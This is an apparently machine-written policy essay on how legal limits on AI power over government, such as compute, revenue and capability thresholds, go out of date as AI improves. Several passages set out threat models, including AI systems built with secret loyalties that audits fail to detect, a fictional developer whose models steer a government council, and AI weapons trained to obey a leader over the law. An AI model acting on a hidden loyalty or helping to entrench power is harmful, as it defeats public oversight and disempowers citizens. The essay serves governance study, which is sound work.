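# Limits on AI Power over Government That Keep Pace with Growing Capability

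## How a limit on AI power over government goes out of date

A limit on artificial intelligence (AI) power over government is a rule meant to keep the final say over public decisions with people who hold public office. The rule may bind an AI system, the company that develops it, or the officials who use it. Lawyers and AI policy researchers have proposed several ways to write such rules, all of which face the problem that AI systems keep gaining abilities while the text of a law stays the same. A threshold or definition that fitted the technology when a legislature passed it may restrain very little a few years later, even though nobody has amended or repealed it.

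These rules try to limit control over governance, which is the ability to decide, block or steer public decisions in a way that elected or appointed officials cannot in practice reverse. A tax office that uses AI to pick returns for audit keeps control as long as its managers can overrule the picks and could go back to the old method next month. If the staff who ran the old method have left and nobody remembers how it worked, the managers still have the legal right to overrule the system but have lost much of the ability to do so. A government can lose sovereignty, the final say over public decisions, one function at a time in this way.

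### Who could hold the control

Control of this kind could end up with an AI system, a developer, or an official or faction that uses AI. A rule that restricts one of them may not restrict the others.

An AI system holds control when a government hands it decisions, such as those about benefits, permits or military targets, and officials can no longer check or undo the results. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the system having goals of its own. Its outputs stand because no one can produce a different answer in time. A system that did pursue its own goals would be a more serious case. *Extreme power concentration*, a survey by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, treats a takeover by such a system as a separate problem, but notes that some of the dynamics that could let AI systems seize power could also let the humans in charge of them do so.

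A developer could hold control because government has come to rely on its products. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, describes an actor that owns indispensable infrastructure, such as computing capacity or the models on which governments and industries depend, and uses that position to dictate terms and resist regulation. It reports that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. These market shares don't show how much control the companies have over public decisions.

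80,000 Hours illustrates the developer's route with an invented company, Apex AI, which automates its own research in 2029. The US government, afraid of China, consolidates the country's AI development under a council of officials and lab executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 the president wants to block a merger that would put 60% of the computing power behind US AI systems in one company. The council's economic models, which run on Apex's architecture, predict collapse, and the president's proposal fails. The story doesn't show how likely such an outcome is, but it shows how a developer could sway a government decision without breaking any ordinary rule about seats or votes. Apex never has a majority on the council.

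An official or faction could keep control by using AI against the rest of the state. Heads of state have historically needed a coalition of military leaders, intelligence services and senior officials, any of whom might challenge them. Stead and Hobbs warn that loyal AI systems could weaken or displace that coalition. 80,000 Hours describes a military case in which a government trains its AI weapons to put a particular leader's orders above the law.

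These cases can overlap. A developer might build a system with a secret loyalty, so that it appears to behave as intended while serving one person or company. A ministry that delegated a task to that system would unknowingly be delegating it to the supplier. A limit on one holder of power can also strengthen another. Stead and Hobbs list seizing AI systems through policy, force or coercion as one way an actor could gain a sudden advantage, so a law that let officials commandeer a developer's models would reduce the developer's leverage and increase the officials' own.

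Stead and Hobbs call the worst outcome extreme AI-driven power concentration, and define it by three components. First, AI must enable a single actor or small group to acquire power, which they define, following the sociologist Max Weber, as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours even when others resist. Second, the actor or group must use that power to severely disempower a majority of people, whether through politics, the economy, force, or control over what people know and believe. Third, the disempowerment must become structurally entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

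This definition sets a much higher bar than control over governance does. A supplier that can veto one agency's decisions, for example, has not disempowered a majority of people. Still, some of the routes to entrenchment that Stead and Hobbs list are fairly ordinary. Alongside values that persist in AI systems after the people who chose them have gone, and a capability lead that no rival can close, they list technological dependency, where a society cannot function without certain systems or the alternatives have disappeared. A rule that took effect only once all three components of the definition were present would be useless, because nobody could enforce it by then. A limit therefore has to apply earlier, to lesser forms of control, when the case for it is weaker.

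### Triggers, caps and three kinds of ageing

A limit has a trigger, which determines whom the rule covers, and a cap, which restricts how much control those actors may hold or what they may do. For example, a rule might bar any company whose systems handle more than a third of a ministry's casework from supplying the software that audits that casework. The one-third threshold is the trigger, and the ban on supplying the audit software is the cap.

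AI law so far has mostly set triggers for legal duties, such as thresholds of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model). These triggers mainly determine which developers must disclose information to the public or a regulator. Very little AI law caps power. Officials may learn from a disclosure that they have become dependent on a supplier, but the supplier does not have to give up any control.

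Both parts can age, and they can do it in three ways:

- The number comes to stand for a different amount of power, as when a compute threshold stays fixed while developers learn to train an equally able model with a tenth of the operations.
- The words come to cover different things, as when "a human official takes the decision" remains true of an official who approves four hundred machine-written rulings a day.
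- Power moves to actors outside the rule's scope, as when a law binds the companies that train large models and a contractor runs a small one inside the cabinet office.

Definitional drift occurs when the numbers or words in a rule come to cover different things while the text stays the same. The phrase also covers the less innocent case in which somebody rewrites the terms and so changes the rule's strength. A fixed number may come to cover hundreds of harmless firms as easily as it comes to miss the dangerous one.

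Measures unrelated to computing, such as headcount, can also go out of date. 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. Headcount is a passable proxy for what an organisation can do as long as large undertakings need large workforces. If AI workers replace human ones, an organisation with forty employees might do what once took forty thousand, and a rule that exempted small employers would exempt it.

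### What legal scholars have made of changing technology

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described this problem for technology in general in 1980 and called it the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, people can still change its course, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes his warning that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Diligence alone would not remove the early ignorance. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, which restates the dilemma for lawyers, explains that young technologies are still changing, and that their effects show only once people have built them into products, deployed them at scale and embedded them in social and economic life.

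A parliament that wants to cap a ministry's use of AI to draft regulations has no harm to point to in the first year. By the tenth, it may have plenty of evidence of harm, but the ministry's staff, records and deadlines may all depend on the drafting system. Collingridge's concern about the later half of the dilemma was that correction would be expensive and slow. AI power over government probably makes this half worse, because the party that would lose from a correction may also have some control over whether it happens. 80,000 Hours warns that people in authority might remove safeguards that had become inconvenient. The early half may be somewhat milder, since researchers have already described the feared outcome in detail, though they disagree about which route leads there and how strong the forces pushing towards it are.

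Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of Collingridge's argument, which was largely about ways around it. He wanted decisions that people could correct later without too much difficulty. He recommended keeping several technical options open, managing entrenchment as it developed, and preferring many small units to a few very large ones that depend on specialised, capital-intensive infrastructure. On this view, a ministry with three interchangeable suppliers is better placed than a ministry with one, regardless of how much anyone knows about the harms. This advice applies more to caps than to triggers, because it concerns how much should depend on any single system or supplier.

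Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, argued in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011) that emerging technologies are developing at an accelerating pace while legal oversight is, if anything, slowing down. He blamed gridlocked legislatures, increasingly rigid regulation and very slow courts. This is the pacing problem, the gap between a technology and the law when the technology changes faster. Marchant argued that it leaves some problems governed by obsolete frameworks and others without meaningful oversight. He also edited *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011) with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. In that book's introduction, Andrew Askland compared regulations that fall behind technology to a snapshot of something in motion. His example was privacy rules, which were written for particular technologies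 and practices that then changed until the wording no longer fit them.

Slow lawmaking can only be part of the explanation, because a legislature that could amend its AI law every week would still have to know what to write. Lyria Bennett Moses, a law professor at the University of New South Wales, has a more basic objection to the idea that law is in a race with technology. She observes in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* that people who say law cannot keep up seldom define what keeping up would mean, and that most new technology requires no change in the law. Killing someone is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly invented device. By the same reasoning, a company that bribes a minister commits bribery even if an AI agent arranges the payment.

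*Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007) sorts the legal problems that some inventions cause into four kinds. This is more useful for AI than the general complaint that law can't keep pace with technology, because each kind of problem needs a different fix.

A limit can go out of date when new technology makes new conduct possible and special laws are needed to ban, restrict or encourage it. Railroads in the 1800s disrupted communities, endangered workers and concentrated economic power, and governments have often set up specialist agencies to deal with such technologies. Secretly loyal AI systems may need special laws today. Laws against corruption and espionage deal with people who betray a public trust, and it is doubtful that they would oblige a supplier to open its model to inspection before a ministry installs it. A legislature that wanted such an inspection would probably have to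 require it expressly.

New technology can also make it unclear how an existing rule applies. Before in vitro fertilisation, the woman who bore a child was also its genetic mother, so a rule that gave custody to "the mother" was clear. Afterwards, these could be two different women, and the rule did not specify which one it meant. The term "decision-maker" may be becoming ambiguous in the same way. Suppose a statute requires the minister to decide an appeal, but an AI system weighs the evidence and writes the reasons, and the minister signs. The system has formed the judgment, and the minister has given it legal force. The statute's drafters had no reason to specify which of these they meant by "decide".

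Rules can also cover too much or too little. Bennett Moses imagines a park that bans vehicles to keep the peace. The ban shuts out a future "bubble car" that makes no noise and bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits, and it may let in a noisy "hover car" that flies above the grass. Similarly, a compute threshold that a legislature adopted to protect government from AI power could cover an enormous weather-forecasting model that has no influence on any public decision, and leave out a small model that writes every briefing the prime minister reads.

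Her last kind is obsolescence, where the facts that justified a rule have changed. Her best example is barbed wire. Some American state legislatures wanted to preserve open grazing, so they let a farmer recover for damage by stray cattle only if he had put up a proper fence. Fencing large tracts was expensive until barbed wire made it cheap. Farmers then enclosed the land, and the statutes no longer kept the range open, though their wording had not changed. A comparable case for AI is a law that protects soldiers who refuse unlawful orders. It restrains a president as long as the orders go through soldiers. If they go to autonomous weapons instead, the law is still in force but no longer restrains the president, because no soldier is there to refuse.

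A limit can also go out of date because it becomes harder to enforce, as when radar detectors help drivers to speed unnoticed. Audits of AI systems could weaken in the same way. 80,000 Hours suggests that if one company's AI is much more sophisticated than everyone else's, outsiders might find it very hard to detect secret loyalties in it. A legal duty to submit to audits could then remain in force while the audits catch less each year.

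Bennett Moses also separates these problems from ordinary bad drafting. Lawmakers often knowingly accept a poor fit between a rule and its purpose because they want a clear rule or need a compromise. When technological change later upsets that trade-off, critics can fairly accuse them of reacting slowly without accusing them of an original mistake. This justifies some patience with the people who set early AI thresholds, but it doesn't justify keeping the thresholds.

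### Whether "technology" is the right target

Bennett Moses also objects that "technology" is often the wrong thing to regulate, a point that affects the design of every limit on AI. UNSW's profile of her lists the problems of treating technology as an object of regulation among her research subjects, and *Recurring Dilemmas* already gives some of the reasons. The word has no single meaning, and grouping legal cases because they all involve technical objects teaches a lawyer about as much as grouping them because they all involve horses. The legal difficulty comes from the new conduct that an invention makes possible. She also argues that careful wording cannot make a statute fair to inventions that nobody has yet imagined, so she looks beyond drafting to the agencies, courts and law reform bodies that interpret and revise the rules.

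Margot Kaminski's *Technological "Disruption" of the Law's Imagined Scene* (2023) discusses the "imagined regulatory scene", the setting policymakers have in mind when they strike a balance between interests. The social use of a technology can change that setting and so undermine the rule's purpose. The same can happen with AI. Government purchasing rules assume that a ministry that buys a tool could buy a different one next time. Once the ministry cannot work without its supplier, that assumption no longer holds, even if the software has not changed since it was bought.

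If that is right, a limit that measures only the model will miss some of the changes that matter most. But the objection should not carry too much weight, because legislatures regulate objects partly because they can count them, and a regulator can usually find out how much computing went into a model more easily than whether a minister still forms her own judgment. *Aligning AI Regulation to Sociotechnical Change* (2021) takes a middle position, proposing to keep the existing approaches, which start from individual AI applications or established fields of law, and to add attention to how, when and why AI applications change social practice.

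### The families of limit

Proposals for limits on AI power over government differ mainly in what they measure. Limits by size set a threshold for training compute, spending or revenue. Limits by capability depend on what a system can do in tests. A third kind measures a system's reach, meaning the number of people who directly interact with it, and dependence on it, meaning how hard it would be for an institution to work without the system or its supplier. A fourth kind reserves certain powers to humans or forbids certain outcomes whatever kind of system is involved, so it doesn't require measuring AI. For every kind, drafters must also decide whether to use fixed numbers or broader standards, and who may revise them and how, for example through an expiry date or a power that the legislature delegates to an agency.

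A fifth view rejects all of these. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that people have the problem backwards, and that the greater danger is what law does to new technology. The article finds the same pattern in cases as different as early printing and today's chatbots: an invention provokes wonder, then fear, then legislation, and the tailored rules prove brittle, suppress experimentation and entrench the companies already in the market. It prefers the existing general-purpose tools of the common law, which judges develop case by case. On this view, a special limit on AI power could protect the largest developers from their competitors.

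## Limits triggered by size

Legislators have mostly used size to decide which AI developers a rule covers, because a developer can measure it before releasing a model. Companies already keep records of training compute, spending and revenue. Dependence on AI takes longer to appear, and by the time a ministry can measure it, the technology is hard to control, as Collingridge's dilemma describes. The best argument for a size threshold is that it lets regulators ask questions while they can still act on the answers, even though size identifies risky systems only roughly.

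### Why regulators chose training compute

A developer can estimate training compute by multiplying the combined speed of its chips by the time they will run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the example of an Nvidia A100, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. A training run of 10^25 operations would take about 53,000 A100s running for a week, or 4,400 running for twelve weeks. Real chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so the true number is higher. Developers have to plan runs of this size, so they already have the figure a regulator would want before training starts.

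The connection between compute and danger is looser. More training compute tends to reduce a model's prediction error, in regular patterns that researchers call scaling laws. Models with lower error tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to be riskier, because people can misuse them for worse things and will rely on them more. None of these correlations is perfect, and Heim and Koessler themselves call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk.

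Supporters of training-compute thresholds defend them because the alternatives are harder to use. A regulator can test a model's abilities only once the model exists, and a developer might tune it to do badly on the test. Cutting training compute generally makes the model worse, so a developer can't easily get below the threshold without weakening the product. Compute also rises with spending. Heim and Koessler estimate, using optimistic rental prices, that the computing power for a final training run cost about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26. A threshold in that range exempts most universities and start-ups.

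*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, makes much the same case to lawyers and says more about enforcement. Cloud companies already bill their customers by the chip-hour, so they could confirm the amount of compute a developer reports without seeing its code or data. A developer could still evade the threshold by training several models that each fall below it and combining their outputs, or by renting machines in a country with no such rule. The industry also has no standard method for measuring and reporting compute.

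The first threshold of this kind came in an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. It required companies to notify the US government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 operations. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than that has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which used the 10^26 figure. A narrower law, Senate Bill 53, used the same figure a year later and added a revenue test for the largest developers.

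The drafters of these thresholds had different aims. No known model had reached 10^26 operations when the US order came out, so its threshold gave officials advance notice of future models. The EU's threshold already covered a handful of models on the market, including GPT-4, and let officials check them.

The consequences of crossing a compute threshold matter at least as much as where it is set. Heim and Koessler want compute to serve only as an initial filter, which brings a model to the regulator's attention and makes its developer examine it. Evaluations and risk assessments would then determine which safeguards the developer must adopt. They compare this to how the US Environmental Protection Agency screens polluted sites. Officials check whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and carry out a full risk assessment only if it does. The AI Act partly follows this pattern,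 since a provider whose model crosses 10^25 may try to show that the model poses no systemic risk.

Heim and Koessler argue that a crude measure should trigger only duties that are light and easy to undo, and that a regulator needs a better measure to impose anything burdensome or final. Under this rule, a compute threshold is a suitable trigger for reporting requirements but not for a ban on deployment.

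### How many models the lines will cover

A fixed compute threshold covers more models each year because developers keep training larger ones. Pistillo and colleagues note that two models had been trained with more than 10^23 operations in 2017, and over 200 had by the time they wrote. A legislature that adopted that threshold in 2017 to single out the most powerful systems would now be supervising a large part of the industry.

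Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the same process for the thresholds now in use. They expected the total computing power available for AI to grow about 4.1-fold a year. To get this figure, they averaged a detailed projection of 3.4-fold growth with the 6.3-fold growth they found in historical data on training compute, giving the projection three times as much weight. They assumed that developers would spend 40% of the total on training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this training share among models of different sizes. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest took about 90% of training compute, and the years since 2017 followed a similar pattern. They ran the calculation 1,000 times, varying their assumptions about growth, the pattern of sizes and how much of the total the largest model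 would take.

They also counted the models that a relative threshold would cover, meaning those trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run so far. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Models covered | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25, running total | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
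| Above 10^26, running total | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The rows for fixed thresholds are cumulative, while the row for the relative threshold counts only each year's new models, so the contrast is smaller than it looks. Subtracting each year's median from the next gives roughly 22 new models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 in 2025 and 48 in 2028. The relative threshold covers about 15 new models each year. By 2028 the EU's threshold would cover about three times as many new models as the relative one, and the gap would still be growing.

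These numbers are rough. Kumar and Manning took their data from a list of notable models kept by the research group Epoch AI, which leaves out many less notable ones, so the medians are probably too low. On the other hand, some of the models they count will fall outside the AI Act, for instance because nobody offers them in Europe. They tested the method on 2020 to 2023 and found that every actual count fell inside their 90% intervals, but this is weaker support than they suggest, because they had used data from those same years to build the method. The forecast that the number of models above fixed thresholds will rise steadily is much more reliable than any particular figure, because it depends only on developers continuing to train large models.

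The forecast also counts models rather than the companies a regulator would deal with. One company may release several models above the threshold in a year, so 165 models could come from a few dozen companies or fewer.

### The same number, a different ability

More models are crossing the threshold, while better architectures and training methods let developers reach a given level of capability with less compute. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, a capability that once needed 10^25 operations needs 10^25 ÷ r^t after t years.

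If r is 3, the requirement falls by a factor of 27 over three years, to about 3.7 × 10^23. If r is 6, it falls by a factor of 216, to about 4.6 × 10^22. In either case, a model that would have triggered the EU's presumption at the start could then fall far below the threshold. The tenfold gap between California's threshold and the EU's equals about 25 months of progress at the slower rate and 15 months at the faster.

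Chips also become cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys from machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. Together with the efficiency gains, this would cut the computing cost of that same capability from $7 million to around $96,000 after three years at the slower rate, or $12,000 at the faster rate. Those figures leave out staff, data and failed experiments, so they understate what a newcomer would spend. Even so, a government contractor or a political party could easily afford the total.

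Both rates are assumptions, and the true rate is not well known. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, puts current gains "on the order of 400% per year", which would fall between them. Heim and Koessler warn that only a few studies have measured algorithmic efficiency and that researchers disagree about which performance test to measure it against. Pistillo and colleagues also report that improvements made after the main training run can be worth as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training. Over three years, the difference between r = 3 and r = 6 grows to a factor of eight. A legislature that scheduled the line to fall by a fixed proportion each year could easily miss its target by that much.

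Some researchers would set the threshold in "effective compute", which adjusts for efficiency much as economists adjust prices for inflation. A law might refer to 10^25 operations at 2023 levels of efficiency. But the adjustment depends on measurements that researchers haven't agreed on, and Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using it for now.

Regulators may have reason to move the threshold in either direction. They have to lower it if they want it to correspond to the same level of capability over time. But a lower threshold covers smaller firms, more of which can now train capable models, so regulators who want to spare those firms have to raise it. The AI Act lets the Commission amend the threshold in light of algorithmic improvements or "increased hardware efficiency". Heim and Koessler suspect that the drafters were confused about hardware efficiency, because cheaper chips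 change who can afford 10^25 operations but not what a model trained with that many operations can do.

Whether a size threshold for limiting AI power over government should rise or fall over time depends on whose power a legislature fears. If it worries that ministries will hand decisions to any system able to take them, the threshold has to fall as models need less compute to reach the same ability, and it will soon cover a great many models. The threshold can instead rise with the largest training runs if the concern is a dominant developer, and a relative threshold does this automatically. The AI Act arguably favors this approach already, since it defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which Heim and Koessler read as a standard that moves with the field.

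A threshold set relative to the largest training runs can also go out of date. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year, a model that equalled the largest will fall below the threshold after about 20 months. A benefits agency may well still be using that model, which is as capable as before, and may depend on it more. One developer's enormous training run could also push all its competitors' models below the threshold overnight.

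### Computing power that the count misses

Training compute may be the wrong thing to measure, which is a more damaging objection than the earlier ones about where to set the threshold. In 2024 the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker questioned whether compute tracked risk at all, and warned that thresholds based on it could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that she had overlooked the limited role they proposed for compute. They also predicted that if the link between compute and risk weakened, it would do so gradually.

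In the autumn of 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained to reason at length before replying. The training used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching good answers. o1 did better the longer it had to think. This extra computation happens when somebody uses the model, so measures of training compute don't include it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point to the smaller version, o1-mini, which outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. Other leading developers soon copied OpenAI's approach.

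Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use compute thresholds to show how a proxy can go wrong. Early rules concentrated on pre-training, the first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Pre-training still matters, but reinforcement learning and run-time computation have become more important relative to it. The paper also recognizes that regulators like such proxies because computing power, revenue and spending are easier to administer than a direct measure of ability, and companies can tell in advance whether a rule will apply to them.

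A legislature can fix part of this problem by counting more of the compute used to develop a model. Heim and Koessler recommended counting pre-training alone, partly because later training usually took only about 1% as much compute. That advice is now outdated, because by mid-2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan were reporting industry estimates that later stages took 10 to 20% of the total. The preamble to the AI Act uses a broader formula that includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, so it is less outdated, but it still leaves out run-time computation.

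Broader counting also raises questions that have to be settled in legal language. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the compute from a training run that failed and had to restart, or from an experimental technique that made no difference. If models come to learn continuously while people use them, training and use may be impossible to separate. Their hardest case is a covered model that discovers a more efficient architecture, which the developer then uses to train a successor that falls below the threshold. It is unclear whether the successor would also be covered, and whether the successor's own successor would be. Different American states might well give different answers, so the same model could be covered in one state and exempt in another.

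Defenders of compute thresholds reply that a filter can be crude. Pistillo and colleagues call the threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". This is a good answer to the complaint that the threshold catches harmless models, because closer scrutiny can clear them and the error leads only to some paperwork. It is a much weaker answer for dangerous models that fall below the threshold, because they never trigger that scrutiny. Run-time computation and more efficient training both cause dangerous models to be missed in this way.

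The AI Act has a partial remedy. The Commission can classify a model trained with fewer than 10^25 floating-point operations as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. But officials have to notice the model first, and the compute threshold was meant to help them do that.

Brundage and colleagues suggest a different safeguard, which is to let technically skilled regulators grant exemptions quickly. A legislature could then set the line low, and regulators could exempt models that didn't need to be covered. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty about efficiency if the regulator has enough skilled staff, and it would need more of them each year as the number of covered models grew. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Newsom requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary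 tools". They advise lawmakers to start from the outcome they want and to provide for replacing the metric as well as updating its value.

### Regulating the firm

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate developers rather than try to define a dangerous model. They suggest that a law might apply to any company whose annual spending on AI research and development, or on computing power, exceeds a set amount. They accept proxies in general, since the law uses them all the time, but object that every proxy based on a model's technical properties depends on how people happen to build models that year.

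A company is a more stable target for regulation than a model. Developers update their models almost weekly, often combine several in one product, and may soon let them learn continuously. Financial and insurance law has long regulated firms whose products change quickly. A rule aimed at the firm can also cover activities not tied to any one model, such as protecting algorithmic secrets or watching for sabotage by staff. Ball adds that it would cover every model a firm builds, including those it keeps for internal use. An unreleased model could still help a company plan a lobbying campaign or draft legislation it favors.

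There would also be far fewer covered actors. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten firms in the United States develop frontier systems. That's a manageable number for a regulator, and it won't grow just because each firm releases more models.

California's SB 53 uses both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. A company becomes a frontier developer by using more than 10^26 operations to train a model. It takes on further duties as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Because affiliates count, a developer can't avoid these duties by moving its models into a subsidiary with no sales.

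Measuring firms in dollars avoids the puzzles about training, but a fixed dollar threshold also becomes looser or stricter over time, depending on what the dollars measure. A threshold based on spending becomes looser. The final version of SB 1047, for example, applied only to models whose training compute cost more than $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's prices, that money would have bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. After three years it would buy 2.7 times as many, and if efficiency had tripled each year, those operations would be equivalent to about 73 times as much training as before. If efficiency had grown sixfold each year, the multiple would be about 580. A company could therefore keep its spending just below the threshold for years while its models became vastly more capable, without ever triggering the limit.

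Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger has the same weakness in a milder form. They would count a company's whole annual research budget, and companies that want to stay in the lead tend to spend whatever they can raise. The threshold would therefore continue to cover the leaders, but a capable follower with modest ambitions could fall below it.

In a fast-growing industry, a fixed revenue threshold will exempt fewer companies each year. A developer that earned $50 million and tripled its sales every year would cross the $500 million threshold shortly after the second year, whether or not its systems had become more dangerous. The leading developers already earn many times that amount, so the threshold no longer distinguishes between them and now mainly exempts small companies. Investors may also fund a laboratory for several years before it sells anything, and it would count as small under a revenue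 test throughout that time.

A firm-based trigger still seems the better choice for limits on political power. Training methods have changed a great deal since 2023, while the leading companies have changed much less. Its main drawback is that it misses anyone who isn't a large developer.

### Size and control over governance

Heim and Koessler link compute to ability and ability to risk. For an AI system to gain control over governance, a government must also use the system for public decisions, and officials must then lose the practical means to reverse what it does. A count of training operations doesn't reflect either step.

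A company with a few dozen employees and modest sales might run a model, trained with 10^23 operations, that drafts rulings for all of a country's immigration appeals. The model would fall far below the EU and California thresholds, but the company could halt the appeals system by withdrawing its service.

A firm's size is somewhat more closely tied to power. A rich company can afford to refuse a government's terms, fight it in court for years or buy up the alternatives. But an official or faction that uses AI against the rest of the state may have no revenue. For example, a president's office that copies a freely available model does no training and crosses no size threshold.

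Under Heim and Koessler's rule about crude measures, size alone is too weak a reason to cap a company's power, because a cap would be a serious imposition. It might bar the company from certain government work or force it to hand over part of its business, and the company couldn't easily recover its losses if the regulator turned out to be wrong. Size alone can justify a duty to disclose, and for this purpose the disclosure should cover government contracts and the public decisions that each system feeds into, as well as the model's dangerous abilities. Heim and Koessler also suggest pairing compute with the number of users to catch the most widely used models.

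They allow an exception where a threshold is so high that it affects only a handful of well-resourced companies. Heim has argued elsewhere that the largest providers of computing power should have to check who their customers are, based on the providers' size alone. The same reasoning could support a few structural limits on the largest AI developers, such as barring them from auditing systems they supply. A fixed threshold would cover more companies as the industry grew, so the threshold would have to rise.

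A limit triggered by a model's share of total training compute might keep pace with growing capability. Kumar and Manning use an estimate of the share of each year's training compute that went into the largest model as a sign of how concentrated the industry is. In their data, GPT-3 accounted for 46% in 2020, and the largest model of 2022 for 15%. If one model takes half, at most two developers can be working at that scale, whereas a share of 5% leaves room for twenty. A trigger written as a share keeps its meaning when chips get cheaper or algorithms improve, because those changes affect both the model's compute and the total. But it would lapse if the field became crowded, even for a supplier that some ministry could no longer do without.

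## Limits triggered by what a system can do

The advantage of a capability threshold is that it covers a system because of what it can do in tests, however the developer built it. If a new training method produces a model with the same score using only a tenth of the operations, the rule still covers that model. A test also reflects computation done at run time, because that computation happens during the test. For example, a coding test would have picked out o1-mini, the small reasoning model that almost certainly fell below SB 1047's compute threshold.

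Testing a model's capabilities also removes one assumption from the argument that it is dangerous. A capability threshold still assumes that more capable models are riskier, but not that more training makes them more capable. *Recital 111* of the EU AI Act, as published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, describes training compute as one approximation of a model's capabilities, to be supplemented by benchmarks. Under Heim and Koessler's rule about crude measures, better evidence about a system's abilities could support heavier duties than compute can, such as barring a ministry from using the system until its supplier has shown that officials can overrule it.

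As Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) point out in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, capability is still an imperfect proxy for risk. Some researchers would rather set thresholds by risk itself, meaning the likelihood and impact of a harm. Raman and colleagues doubt that this gives a usable threshold for rare or novel catastrophes, because the estimates rest on debatable assumptions and may span a very broad range. With capability thresholds, a regulator can at least give two models the same test and compare the results.

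### Turning test scores into a legal threshold

Recital 111 doesn't specify which tests should decide whether a model matches the most advanced ones. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggested a method to the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. The Commission hasn't adopted this outside study as its position.

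The authority would start by choosing benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, perhaps with the help of an expert group. Hobbhahn and colleagues want benchmarks that researchers generally accept, that measure broad abilities, and that anyone can obtain. A benchmark is probably too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days. It is saturated, and so no longer usable, once the three best models score within one percentage point of the maximum. Their suggested basket has six benchmarks:

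- MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam with ten options per question
- GPQA-diamond, questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour
- MATH-level-5, the hardest level of a mathematics test
- HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks
- 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on software repairs
- a reduced version of MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning engineering

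The authority then combines the scores into one number, which can summarise a good deal because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. It first puts the benchmarks on a common scale, then uses principal components analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that varies most across the models. A model's capability score is the sum of w × (x − m) ÷ s over all the benchmarks, where x is the model's score on a benchmark, m and s are the average and spread of all the models' scores on it, and w is the weight the analysis gives it.

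Hobbhahn and colleagues tried this on 33 models and four of the benchmarks. The calculation simplified to a weighted sum of the test scores, each written as a number from 0 to 1. The authority multiplies the MMLU-Pro score by 2.60, GPQA-diamond by 3.27, MATH-level-5 by 2.30 and HumanEval by 1.98, adds the results and subtracts 5.25.

The resulting number captured 69% of the variation among the models. Once the benchmarks were on a common scale, their weights were almost equal, so a plain average would have ranked the models similarly. The study includes a simplified version for an authority that wants the public to be able to follow the calculation.

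Finally, the authority compares each model with a reference model it considers borderline. The study used OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example. GPT-4o's scores of 73.5%, 43.9%, 47.6% and 90.2% give a capability score of 0.99, or 0.98 with the rounded weights above. Nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o, scored at least that high. Mistral Large fell short by 0.05 and would have qualified with another 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond.

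Developers would run the cheap tests first to save money. Under the study's illustrative figures, a model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further testing. The others would go on to GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, and developers would run the costly software tasks only on models that did well enough on those tests.

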